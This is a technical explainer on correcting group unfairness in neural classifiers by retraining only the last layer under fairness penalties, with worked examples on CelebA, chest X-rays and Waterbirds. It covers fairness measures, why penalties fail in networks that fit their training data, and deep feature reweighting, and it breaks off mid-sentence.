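# Retraining the Last Layer of a Neural Network under Fairness Penalties: Method, Evidence and Costs

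## Classifiers, group fairness measures and the places where a correction can be made

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "blond" or "not blond" for a photograph, or "will repay" or "will default" for a loan application. Developers usually build one by standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation, which adjusts the model's weights to make the average error on labelled examples as low as possible. The average can be low even when the error rate is high for a small part of the population. If error rates differ by gender, race or age, the model has the kind of unfairness that group fairness research studies.

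Last-layer retraining under a fairness penalty is one way to correct unfairness in a neural network. It refits only the final layer of a trained network, adding a term to the training objective that grows with the measured difference between demographic groups. Researchers disagree about whether this is enough. Some argue that earlier layers must change too, while others would adjust the outputs and leave all the weights unchanged.

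### The feature extractor and the last layer

Most neural classifiers end in the same way. The layers before the last one, together the feature extractor, turn an input x into a list of numbers z₁, z₂, …, z_d, the features. The last layer then computes a weighted sum of those features for each class c:

logit_c = w_c1·z₁ + w_c2·z₂ + … + w_cd·z_d + b_c

Here the w's are the weights for that class and b_c is a constant. The result is the class's raw score, or logit. A fixed function called the softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities that add up to one. With two classes, only the difference between the logits matters, so the prediction is "blond" exactly when a single weighted sum of the features, plus a constant, is above zero.

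In *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) write the network as w∘Φ, where the last layer w takes the output of the feature extractor Φ. Their network is ResNet-18, a standard image model whose feature extractor produces 512 features. A two-class last layer therefore has 1,026 parameters, out of roughly eleven million in the network.

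*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes the last-layer weights as the importance of each feature for a class, and an invented case with two features shows what that means. Let z₁ measure how light the hair is and z₂ how feminine the face looks, and let the sum for "blond" be 2z₁ + 1.5z₂ − 2. A blond woman with z₁ = 0.9 and z₂ = 1 scores 1.3, and the prediction is "blond". A blond man with equally light hair and z₂ = 0 scores −0.2, and the prediction is wrong. If the sum becomes 2z₁ − 1, both score 0.8. The features are the same as before, and only the way the last layer combines them has changed. (Real features rarely have such tidy meanings.)

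### Blond hair and gender in CelebA

The blond-hair example comes from CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each, introduced in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014). *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) used it to test for uneven performance. The model predicts hair colour, and gender is the sensitive attribute, the characteristic across which the model is meant to be fair. The two hair-colour labels and two genders define four groups.

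| Group | Training | Share of training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% | 182 | 180 |
| All | 162,770 | | 19,867 | 19,962 |

Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. A model that labelled every one of them as not blond, but made no other mistakes, would still be right on more than 99% of the training images, so standard training puts little weight on getting this group right. The test set has only 180 images of blond men, so misclassifying one more photograph lowers the measured accuracy for the group by more than half a percentage point.

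Predicting hair colour on CelebA is a stand-in for decisions with real consequences, such as hiring or lending, and is useful because the dataset's imbalance is large and well documented. *ExMap* (2024) notes that the dataset has one binary gender tag, "Male", and according to *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), paid annotators assigned the labels. A fairness figure on CelebA therefore concerns gender as an annotator perceived it in a photograph.

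*HSFM* (2026) still uses the same benchmark split and adds a harder version, whose training set has 5,000 images each of blond women and non-blond men but only 100 from each of the other two groups.

A second face dataset, UTKFace, covers ages from 0 to 116. Mao and colleagues use it to predict whether a person is older than 35, again with gender as the sensitive attribute. It is smaller, and its groups are much more balanced, with 4,931 younger women, 4,133 younger men, 3,301 older men and 1,858 older women among its 14,223 training images.

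### Four measures of group fairness

Suppose a hair-colour classifier has labelled 100 women and 100 men, with these invented results:

| | Blond, predicted blond | Blond, predicted non-blond | Non-blond, predicted blond | Non-blond, predicted non-blond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| Men | 12 | 8 | 2 | 78 |

In the formulas below, y is the true label (1 for blond), ŷ is the prediction, and a is the sensitive attribute (0 for men, 1 for women).

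Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires that the model give the positive label equally often in both demographic groups:

P(ŷ = 1 | a = 0) = P(ŷ = 1 | a = 1)

The classifier labels 50 of the 100 women and 14 of the 100 men blond, so the rates are 0.50 and 0.14 and the gap is 0.36. The formula does not use the true labels, and Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raise two objections to this in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. First, a lender could satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one demographic group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the acceptance rates matched. Second, demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever the outcome is more common in one demographic group. In the table, 50 women and 20 men are actually blond, so perfect predictions would still leave a gap of 0.30. Raising the men's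 rate to 0.50 would mean labelling at least 30 non-blond men blond. Mao and colleagues leave the measure out of their experiments for reasons like these.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds instead, which makes the same comparison separately among people with the same true label:

P(ŷ = 1 | a = 0, y) = P(ŷ = 1 | a = 1, y), for y = 0 and for y = 1

For y = 1, equalized odds compares true positive rates, the share of blond people whom the model labels blond. The rate is 0.90 for women (45 of 50) and 0.60 for men (12 of 20). For y = 0, it compares false positive rates, the share of people who aren't blond whom the model labels blond. This rate is 0.10 for women (5 of 50) and 0.025 for men (2 of 80). The equalized odds gap is the larger of the two differences, here 0.30. A perfect predictor has a gap of zero. Equal opportunity, a weaker condition from the same paper, compares only true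 positive rates.

Papers combine the two differences into one number in different ways. *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks* (Savani, White and Govindarajulu, 2020) also uses an "average odds difference", the mean of the two differences with their signs kept. For the table above, it is about 0.19. The two terms would have partly cancelled if the women's false positive rate had been lower than the men's, so figures under the two conventions are not comparable.

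Accuracy equality requires equal error rates overall:

P(ŷ ≠ y | a = 0) = P(ŷ ≠ y | a = 1)

The classifier makes ten mistakes among the women (5 + 5) and ten among the men (8 + 2). The gap is zero, so the model is perfectly fair by this measure, even though it misses 40% of blond men and only 10% of blond women. Its accuracy on the many non-blond men, who are easy to classify, offsets its errors on the few blond men. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) says the measure is not commonly used because it blends two kinds of accuracy in this way.

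Max-min fairness drops the comparison between demographic groups and looks only at whoever fares worst. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, define the fair model as the one that solves

max over models h of ( min over groups s of U_s(h) )

where U_s(h) is the expected utility of model h for group s, in practice some measure of accuracy. The answer depends on what counts as a group. If the groups are simply women and men, the lowest accuracy in the table is 0.90. Mao and colleagues take the minimum over the four combinations of label and attribute, where the accuracies are 0.90 for blond women, 0.90 for non-blond women, 0.60 for blond men and 0.975 for non-blond men. Worst-group accuracy is then 0.60.

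Max-min fairness allows inequality as long as the worst-off group gains, whereas the parity measures can improve when somebody is made worse off. If the classifier misclassifies 15 more blond women and nothing else changes, the women's true positive rate falls from 0.90 to 0.60, level with the men's, and the equalized odds gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.075. The men gain nothing, worst-group accuracy stays at 0.60, and the accuracy gap rises from zero to 0.15. Lahoti and colleagues argue for max-min fairness because they consider such levelling down often unreasonable in fields like health care and face recognition.

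Some of the disagreement between measures comes from base rates, the actual frequency of the outcome in each demographic group. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* gives a parole example in which half of the women and a third of the men succeed on parole. The algorithm's false positive and false negative rates are 0.40 for both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds and accuracy equality. Yet its predictions of success are wrong for 40% of the women and 57% of the men predicted to succeed. Retuning the algorithm for men lowers their figure to 40%, but their false negative rate then drops to 0.20 and equalized odds no longer holds. Caton and Haas (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, found no clear guideline on which measure is best. Whoever applies a fairness penalty has to choose a measure beforehand, and a model that improves on that measure may not improve on the others,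 or may get worse on them.

### Where a correction can enter

Surveys usually sort fairness methods by the stage at which they intervene. Pre-processing changes the data, in-processing changes the training, and post-processing changes the trained model's outputs. In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected 341 publications on tabular data and counted 123 on pre-processing, 212 on in-processing and 56 on post-processing, with 70 publications in more than one category. Savani and colleagues added a fourth stage, which they named intra-processing, that edits the weights of an already trained network.

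| What changes | Original training data | Access to the weights | Group labels while fitting | Sensitive attribute at the time of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The data | Needed | Not needed; a new model follows | Needed | Usually not needed |
| The training of the whole network | Needed | Needed, with control of the objective | Needed | Not needed |
| A trained network's weights | Not necessarily; a smaller labelled set can do | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
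| The outputs | Not needed; a smaller labelled set will do | Not needed; scores are enough | Needed | Usually needed |

A correction to the data might give rare groups more weight, draw a sample with equal numbers from each group, or alter labels. Any standard learning algorithm can then train on the corrected data. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), the weakness of these methods is that they often lack strong guarantees about how much accuracy the final model will lose.

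Changing the training usually means adding a fairness penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = average prediction error + α × fairness penalty

The penalty weight α sets the balance between the two terms, and α = 0 gives standard training. Gradient-based training needs a quantity that varies smoothly, which a count of mistakes does not, so penalties typically use the model's predicted probabilities or its loss on each demographic group. The approach is flexible because, as *FRAPPÉ* (Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues, 2023) points out, a developer who wants a new notion of fairness only has to quantify violations of it and use that number as the penalty. The penalty uses the sensitive attribute during training, but the finished network takes only the photograph as input. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, correcting during training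 typically gives the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because it optimises both at once. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) lists two drawbacks, heavy computation and methods that fit only particular models.

Full retraining is awkward for a developer who has downloaded a large general-purpose network and adapted it to a task. Savani and colleagues had this situation in mind when they defined an intra-processing method as one that takes a trained network and a dataset, usually not the original training data, and returns new weights. Last-layer retraining fits this definition. One example is fair deep feature reweighting (FDR), Mao and colleagues' method, which combines a fairness penalty with a balanced set. However, the terms are not used consistently. Mao and colleagues describe applying in-processing techniques to the last layer,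 and *BiMi Sheets* (2025) reserves "intra-processing" for methods that act while the model is in use and need no further training, which would exclude last-layer retraining.

Adjusting the outputs requires the least access to the model, so a hospital or bank that buys predictions from a vendor and sees only the scores can still do it. The standard technique sets a separate decision threshold for each demographic group, so the operator must know the sensitive attribute of every person being scored. Ţifrea and colleagues avoid this requirement by learning a correction that depends only on the input and adding it to the model's score.

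The law often determines whether the sensitive attribute is available when a classifier is used. Lahoti and colleagues cite the American rule that creditors may not, with some exceptions, request or collect information about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, even though regulators expect them to lend fairly. These lenders find group-specific thresholds hard to use, but they can still use methods that need group labels only during fitting if they can obtain a labelled dataset.

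## Why fairness penalties fail when the whole network is trained

Researchers first added fairness penalties to linear classifiers and small networks, which make many mistakes even on their training data. A modern image network has millions of weights and can label nearly every training image correctly. Its error rates on those images are then close to zero for both women and men, so the difference between the rates is also close to zero, even if its error rates on new images differ widely.

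### How the penalty vanishes

The simplest penalty in Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, is the equal loss penalty:

total loss = L + α × |L_women − L_men|

Here L is the average prediction loss over all training examples, and the other two terms are the average losses for women and for men. Suppose that early in training the loss is 0.30 for women and 0.50 for men. With α = 1 the penalty adds 0.20, and training can reduce the total by bringing the two losses closer together. Once the network has fitted the data, the losses might be 0.001 and 0.002, which leaves a penalty of 0.001. The gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, also shrinks, because each example's contribution is proportional to the difference between the predicted probability and the true label. Raising α helps little because it multiplies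 a penalty and a gradient that are already close to zero.

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, put the argument formally. They split a demographic group's expected error on new data into noise N (people disagreeing about the right label), bias B (systematic errors, which also show up in training) and variance V (the extra error from generalising to new data). The expected unfairness between groups A and B is then:

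|(N_A + B_A + V_A) − (N_B + B_B + V_B)|

In a small model, N and B are the largest terms, and a developer can estimate both from the training data. Image datasets usually record one label per picture, so N is zero. A large network fits those labels, so B is close to zero. Only |V_A − V_B| remains, and the training data contain no information about it. Zietlow and colleagues conclude that a penalty on error rates needs held-out data in such networks.

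They exempt demographic parity, because even perfect predictions leave a gap for that penalty to act on (0.22 on the CelebA training images).

### Chest X-rays and face recognition

Cherepanova and colleagues tested several fairness penalties on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. They tuned all of a DenseNet-121, an image network pretrained on everyday photographs, to detect five conditions. They used 223,413 X-rays, 80% for training and 20% for validation, and tested the network on a separate set of 234 images labelled by radiologists.

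The performance measure is AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the decision threshold changes. AUC equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The table shows the difference in AUC between men and women, averaged over the five conditions.

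| Method | α | Training gap | Validation gap | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | – | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal loss penalty | 100 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equal loss penalty | 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.069 |
| Equalized odds penalty | 100 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.062 |
| Equalized odds penalty | 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Disparate impact penalty | 100 | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.056 |
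| Disparate impact penalty | 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Training on the worse-off sex's loss | – | 0.052 | 0.008 | 0.049 |

With standard training, the gap on the training images was already 0.002, so the penalty had almost nothing to correct. The stronger equalized odds penalty left that gap unchanged, but the test gap rose from 0.047 to 0.087.

We can be more certain that the penalty failed to help than that it did harm. The test gaps come from 234 images, so a few patients can change them a lot. On the validation set of roughly 44,700 images, the gap was 0.007 both with and without the equalized odds penalty. The penalties also do not target AUC. The disparate impact penalty, for example, targets a form of demographic parity, and there is no particular reason to expect that to equalise AUC.

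The face recognition experiment is a clearer case of overfitting, because the penalty worked on the training data. The network learned to identify 9,177 people from CelebA, and the test used photographs of 1,000 other people. With standard training, a ResNet-18 was 4.6 percentage points more accurate on men than on women in the test. An equal loss penalty with α = 0.5 removed the difference on the training data, but lowered training accuracy from over 94% to about 80% for both sexes. The test gap fell only from 4.6 to 4.3 points.

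Face recognition systems discard the last layer after training and match new faces by their features. Cherepanova and colleagues therefore considered whether the network had become fair only in the discarded layer. They restored the layer and used it to classify validation photographs, but fairness was no better, so they attributed the failure to overfitting.

The fairness a network learns can be limited to the people in its training set. When a different intervention forced a larger ResNet-152 to separate women's faces more widely, the gender gap fell from 6.3 to 1.4 points on new photographs of people in the training set, but rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points on people outside it.

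### Applying the penalty to held-out data

Cherepanova and colleagues also tried computing the penalty on images kept out of the prediction loss, which should help if the problem is that the network has memorised its training images. They still tuned the whole network. On the X-rays, all three penalties gave a larger test gap than the 0.047 of standard training. The gap was 0.062 with the equal loss penalty, 0.091 with equalized odds and 0.054 with disparate impact.

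One proposed explanation is that a network with millions of adjustable weights overfits the penalty even when it is computed on held-out images. Another is that the penalties are poor proxies for the AUC gap. The second has more direct support here, since the AUC gap did not shrink even on the images used for the penalty, where it went from 0.007 to between 0.008 and 0.010.

The paper's face recognition results are mixed, despite its summary claim that fairness on the test set worsened in every case. For ResNet-18, the gap fell slightly at α = 0.5, from 4.8 to 4.3 points, but rose to 6.0 at α = 1, and at α = 3 the network could hardly recognise anyone.

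### When evening out sex widens the gap by age

The equal loss penalty with α = 100 was the one clear success on the X-rays. Its largest effect was on consolidation, a condition in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung. For this condition, the AUC gap between men and women fell from 0.088 to 0.016, mostly because the AUC for men dropped from 0.896 to 0.835, while the AUC for women rose from 0.808 to 0.819. The differences between age groups grew.

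Cherepanova and colleagues use the term "fairness gerrymandering" for cases where a model becomes fairer on one attribute but less fair on another that the penalty does not cover. They attribute this to similar images lying close together in feature space, so that moving the decision boundary to help one demographic group can flip the predictions for a whole cluster of people who share another characteristic, such as age or skin tone. The age result is suggestive at best, because the 234 test images include few patients in each age band.

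The face recognition model with the wider separation for women showed a similar pattern. Dark-skinned people appeared in 6.3% of the validation images it newly got wrong, compared with 3.8% of those it newly got right. On a separate dataset with race labels, its accuracy fell by 4.6 points for Asian faces and 2.6 points for Indian faces.

### How much regularisation restores

The obvious remedy is to stop the network from fitting its training data so closely. Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues tested this in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022), using MinDiff, a penalty from the TensorFlow machine learning library. MinDiff compares the model's score distributions for men and women among examples with the positive label, which here is blond hair.

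Experiments with CelebA hair-colour networks of different widths first confirmed the failure. Networks of width 11 or more could fit the whole training set. At width 5, MinDiff with a penalty weight of 1.5 cut the gap in false negative rates between blond men and blond women from 48.8 to 37.1 percentage points. At width 64, the gap went from 42.5 to 41.6 points, a change within the margin of error. In a large network, the gap on the training data and the prediction loss both reached zero after about 20,000 of 48,000 training steps, and the penalty had no further effect.

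Under standard training, the widest network had a smaller gap than the narrowest, so size alone was not the problem. *How Does Overparametrization Affect Performance on Minority Groups?* (Roy et al., 2025) reports a compatible result for a simplified regression model, in which extra parameters either help the minority group or do not harm it.

Veldanda and colleagues then combined MinDiff with techniques that limit how closely a network fits its training data. Early stopping ends training when the loss on validation data stops improving. Weight decay discourages large weights. Flooding reverses the direction of training whenever the prediction loss drops below a chosen level, which keeps the loss from reaching zero. To compare the results, they set separate decision thresholds for men and women to keep the gap in their false negative rates within 10 percentage points, then measured the overall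 test error.

| Training on CelebA | Error at width 5 | Error at width 19 | Error at width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 5.92% | 6.51% | 5.76% |
| MinDiff | 6.36% | 6.54% | 6.07% |
| MinDiff, weaker weight decay | 5.82% | 6.53% | 5.08% |
| MinDiff, stronger weight decay | 6.15% | 5.82% | 6.57% |
| MinDiff, early stopping | 6.37% | 5.63% | 4.70% |
| MinDiff, flooding (higher level) | 6.30% | 5.25% | 4.67% |

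For the widest network, MinDiff was slightly harmful alone but clearly useful with early stopping or flooding. No technique was best in every setting. Flooding worked best for the larger networks on CelebA but helped little on a second dataset.

The comparison includes no network trained with early stopping or flooding but without the penalty, so the table cannot show how much of the gain comes from MinDiff. With early stopping at width 64, the error fell from 5.45% to 4.79% as the penalty weight rose from 0.5 to 1, which is some indirect evidence that the penalty contributed. With flooding, the error hardly changed (4.80% and 4.77%).

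Zietlow and colleagues warn that early stopping can also narrow a gap by making the model worse for everybody. Most of the fairness methods they tried on CelebA had this effect, reducing accuracy even for the worse-off demographic group. The lower overall error in the MinDiff experiment is evidence against a general decline, but we can infer little from it about blond men, who make up less than 1% of the images.

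Ordinary training choices can also change fairness, even without a fairness penalty. *FairTune*, by Dutt, Bohdal and colleagues (2023), cites a medical imaging benchmark in which no existing fairness method significantly beat standard training once all methods were tuned with equal care. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that pretraining and the choice of optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, consistently affected the balance between fairness and accuracy.

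### What remains of the argument for freezing layers

Overfitting is the usual reason for retraining only the last layer, and the background to Mao and colleagues' comparison of full and last-layer training on CelebA. A layer with about a thousand weights can memorise far less than a network with eleven million. But freezing the other layers is not enough to prevent overfitting, as Veldanda and colleagues found on their second dataset.

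That dataset, Waterbirds, contains bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with the background as the sensitive attribute. The researchers froze a pretrained ResNet-18, used a random transformation to turn its features into a list of 10 to 10,000 numbers, and trained only a linear classifier on top. MinDiff narrowed the gap when the list was short. Beyond about 400 numbers, the classifier could fit all 4,795 training images and MinDiff stopped working, as it had in the large CelebA networks. The penalty's effect therefore depends on whether the trainable part can fit the training data, even when that part is a single layer.

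Retraining the last layer on the original training images is also a problem if the full network already labels them all correctly. The existing last layer then makes no errors on the frozen features, so the error-based penalty is near zero before retraining begins. Last-layer retraining needs images that the feature extractor has not already fitted, or regularisation that prevents a perfect fit.

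Fresh images from rare groups are scarce. The CelebA validation set has 182 blond men, so a balanced set drawn from it holds at most 728 images, not many more than the 512 features of a ResNet-18. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out what this ratio does to a simpler correction, in which errors on the rarer class count for more. Let π be the rarer class's share of the data, r the ratio of the common class to the rare one, and δ the number of features divided by the number of retraining examples. Under their assumptions (bell-shaped feature distributions and a squared loss), the weight that equalises the two classes' errors is:

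weight = r + (r − 1) × δ / (2π − δ)

When data is plentiful, δ is near zero and the right weight is r, the usual choice. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per feature, r is 4 but the right weight is 7. With 2.5 examples per feature or fewer, no weight equalises the errors. In experiments on CelebA hair texture, smaller retraining sets also tended to need larger weights. The formula covers weighting, not fairness penalties, but it shows that even a last layer can be too large for its data.

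Other recent tests also suggest that the amount of data matters. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained networks on COMPAS, a table of criminal records used to predict reoffending. With every method, fairness was worse on new data than in training, and this gap was largest with small training sets. Some penalties doubled the gap compared with standard training. These were demographic parity penalties, which Zietlow and colleagues describe as exempt from vanishing, so a penalty that doesn't vanish can still overfit.

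Laakom and colleagues also show that one example can shift a measure of equalized odds by at most 2/(n + 2), where n is the size of the smallest group. This limit is about 0.011 for 182 blond men and about 0.0014 for the 1,387 blond men in the training set. With one penalty and 2,500 training examples, drawing half of each training batch from each sex reduced the test gap in demographic parity from 0.026 to 0.003.

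Ţifrea and colleagues found the same dependence on data when they used MinDiff on Adult, a census dataset for predicting income. When only one training example in a thousand had a group label, the fairness gap disappeared on the training set but kept growing on the test set. When labels were plentiful, the gap stayed low on both sets.

Freezing also works poorly if the features do not suit the task. Dutt and colleagues compared tuning the whole network with training only a new last layer on frozen features learned from everyday photographs. They used seven medical datasets and no fairness penalty. The frozen version had a larger average AUC gap between demographic groups (7.1 points against 4.6) and a lower AUC for the worse-off group (73.4 against 76.7). Tuning only the attention layers raised the worse-off group's AUC to 77.9 but left a gap of 5.7. The frozen features had never been adapted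 to medical images, whereas Mao and colleagues freeze a network already trained on the task.

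## The case for retraining only the last layer under a fairness penalty

Mao and colleagues argue that standard training already learns the features a task needs, so the rest of the network can be frozen and only the last layer corrected. A network trained in the ordinary way on CelebA misses most blond men, but in their view it has still learned to recognise blond hair. They attribute the errors to the last layer, which gives too much weight to features that reveal gender.

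The claim comes from research on spurious correlations, patterns that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection with it. One example is gender in CelebA, where 94% of the blond people in the training images are women.

### Retraining the classification head

Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) explored an early version of this idea in *Fairness via Representation Neutralization*. They asked whether they could leave the biased features alone and correct only the classification head (the last layer or last few layers). Most fairness methods at the time instead tried to remove information about gender or race from the features, which is hard to do completely and can also destroy useful information.

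They trained a network normally, froze the lower layers and retrained the head, which has two layers by default, on features averaged over pairs of people who have the same label but differ in the sensitive attribute. The earlier example with two features shows why this helps. Let z₁ again measure how light the hair is and z₂ how feminine the face looks. A blond woman (0.9, 1) and a blond man (0.9, 0) average to (0.9, 0.5), while a non-blond woman (0.2, 1) and a non-blond man (0.2, 0) average to (0.2, 0.5). Since z₂ is 0.5 in both averages, the head can only use z₁ to tell blond from non-blond.

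The target for each average is the mean of the two probabilities the original network assigned, after these are made less extreme. An extra term penalises changes in the prediction as the mixture shifts from half and half towards one of the two people. When group labels are missing, Du and colleagues guess them from the confidence of a second, deliberately biased network.

One test used MEPS, a medical expenditure dataset, to predict high use of health care and compared white and non-white people. The equalized odds measure used here adds the differences between the groups' true and false positive rates, keeping their signs, so a score of zero is best. Standard training scored −0.210 with an accuracy of 0.862. Retraining two layers scored −0.099 with an accuracy of 0.839, and retraining only the last layer scored −0.076 with an accuracy of 0.837. Retraining only the last layer was also fairer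 than retraining two layers for recognising wavy hair in CelebA (−0.052 against −0.290), but its accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower.

Du and colleagues also tested whether retraining changed what the head relied on. They fitted two linear classifiers on the Adult income data, one to predict sex from the features and another to approximate the head. The cosine similarity between the weights for "male" and the weights for "high income" fell from 0.272 to 0.075 after retraining, so the head's predictions depended less on features associated with men.

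Their results leave room for improving the features. On MEPS, they also retrained the head of a network whose lower layers had already been trained with an equalized odds penalty, and the measure improved to −0.049, with an accuracy of 0.834.

### Evidence that networks learn more than they use

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested the claim about features more directly. They trained a ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds, in which the background is the spurious feature, and tested it on birds with backgrounds and on the same kind of birds against plain grey.

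| Training images | Worst-group accuracy with backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% of images | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Removing the background from the test images raised worst-group accuracy from 38.4% to 94.0% without any retraining, even for a network that had never seen a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the logits for a full picture are close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and for the background alone. The network recognises the bird, but a conflicting background can contribute more to the logits than the bird does.

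This ResNet-50 had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and may have learned about birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained a smaller network from scratch on artificial images made of two halves. The upper half shows a handwritten 0 or 1. The lower half, which determines the label and is harder to classify, shows a 7 or a 9 in one dataset, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in a third.

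When the upper digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the network got every image wrong in the worst group, where the two halves disagreed. A new last layer fitted to balanced data still recovered the lower digit with about 99% accuracy. But a control network, trained only on the upper digits and then given a new last layer in the same way, reached 92.5%, so much of the result needed no training on the lower half. When the lower half showed clothes or vehicles, the control did about as well as the main network, which suggests that the main network had learned little about those images.

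The main network beat the control on all three datasets when the upper digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of training images, which left some counterexamples. CelebA also has counterexamples, since about 6% of the blond people in its training set are men.

### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues turned this finding into a method called deep feature reweighting. It discards the last layer of a trained network and fits a new one to a balanced set, with no fairness penalty. They drew the set from validation data and kept every example of the smallest group, which for CelebA gives 182 images per group. The set then has fewer images than the ResNet-50 has features, so they used regularisation that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. They also averaged the weights fitted to ten random balanced sets.

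The table compares this method with standard training and with group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' method, which trains the whole network while giving more weight to groups with high losses. Each cell shows worst-group accuracy followed by mean accuracy. The last two datasets are text. In MultiNLI the task is to decide how two sentences are related, and negation words are the spurious feature. In CivilComments the task is to recognise toxic comments, and the groups depend on which demographics a comment mentions.

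| Dataset | Standard training | Group DRO | Deep feature reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% / 98.1% | 91.4% / 93.5% | 92.9% / 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% / 95.3% | 88.9% / 92.9% | 88.3% / 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% / 82.8% | 77.7% / 81.4% | 74.7% / 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% / 92.1% | 69.9% / 88.9% | 70.1% / 87.2% |

Deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer, roughly matched group DRO on three datasets and fell three points short on MultiNLI. It needs group labels only for the validation set, whereas group DRO needs them for the whole training set.

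Fitting the last layer to held-out images worked significantly better than reusing training images, as one would expect if the network has already fitted them. Kirichenko and colleagues balance the groups by discarding surplus examples. In earlier work they cite, balancing the groups by drawing rare examples more often did not produce robust classifiers.

Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture rather than shape. In their experiments, one such network went by shape in only 21.4% of images where the two conflicted. Retraining its last layer on pictures with the original textures removed raised the figure to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those pictures gave 81.4%. The feature extractor evidently contained some information about shape, but much less than full training could produce.

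*Fairness via Adversarial Attribute Neighbourhood Robust Learning* (Qi, Ardeshir and colleagues, 2022) describes a related method that keeps all the examples and changes their weights. It gives more weight to people whose features resemble those of people with the same label in the other demographic group. For example, a blond man whose features are close to those of blond women would count for more than one whose features are far from theirs. The method can correct the classification head on frozen features, and another version trains the feature extractor.

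### How fair deep feature reweighting works

FDR adds a fairness penalty to deep feature reweighting. Mao and colleagues presented it in 2023 at a machine learning workshop on spurious correlations.

1. Train a ResNet-18 on the 162,770 training images with standard training. This step needs hair-colour labels but no gender labels.
2. Freeze the feature extractor. Every image now corresponds to a fixed list of 512 numbers.
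3. Build a balanced set from the training and validation images. Together these contain 1,387 + 182 = 1,569 blond men. Take all of them and 1,569 images from each of the other three groups, which makes 6,276 images.
4. Discard the old last layer and train a new one from scratch on the balanced set, with a fairness penalty in the loss.
5. Choose the penalty weight α, along with the other settings, by comparing results on validation data.

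The problem is small enough for the fourth step to use all 6,276 images in every update of the weights, since the features never change and can be calculated once. This method, called full-batch gradient descent, suits a fairness penalty because a difference between demographic groups cannot be measured from a single image and is noisy in a small sample.

Choosing α is difficult because the balanced set already includes all 182 blond men in the standard validation set, leaving none there for an independent check. Kirichenko and colleagues avoided this problem when setting the strength of their regularisation by fitting the last layer to half of the validation data and comparing settings on the other half. They refitted the layer to all the data only after choosing a setting.

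The balanced set also reuses many images that trained the feature extractor, including 1,387 of the 1,569 blond men. The penalty could therefore have fallen to zero here too, but a new last layer trained without a penalty still made errors on the set. It labelled 90.7% of the images correctly and had an equalized odds gap of 0.120.

### The three objectives

Mao and colleagues tested one objective for each of three fairness measures. In the formulas, L is the average prediction loss, pᵢ is the predicted probability that person i is blond, yᵢ is 1 for blond people and 0 for others, and aᵢ is 1 for women and 0 for men.

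For equalized odds, training minimises

L + α × (F + M)

F = | Σ pᵢ(1 − yᵢ)aᵢ / Σ aᵢ − Σ pᵢ(1 − yᵢ)(1 − aᵢ) / Σ (1 − aᵢ) |

M = | Σ (1 − pᵢ)yᵢaᵢ / Σ aᵢ − Σ (1 − pᵢ)yᵢ(1 − aᵢ) / Σ (1 − aᵢ) |

F concerns non-blond people whom the model labels blond, and M concerns blond people whom it misses.

For accuracy equality, it minimises the equal loss penalty from the X-ray experiments:

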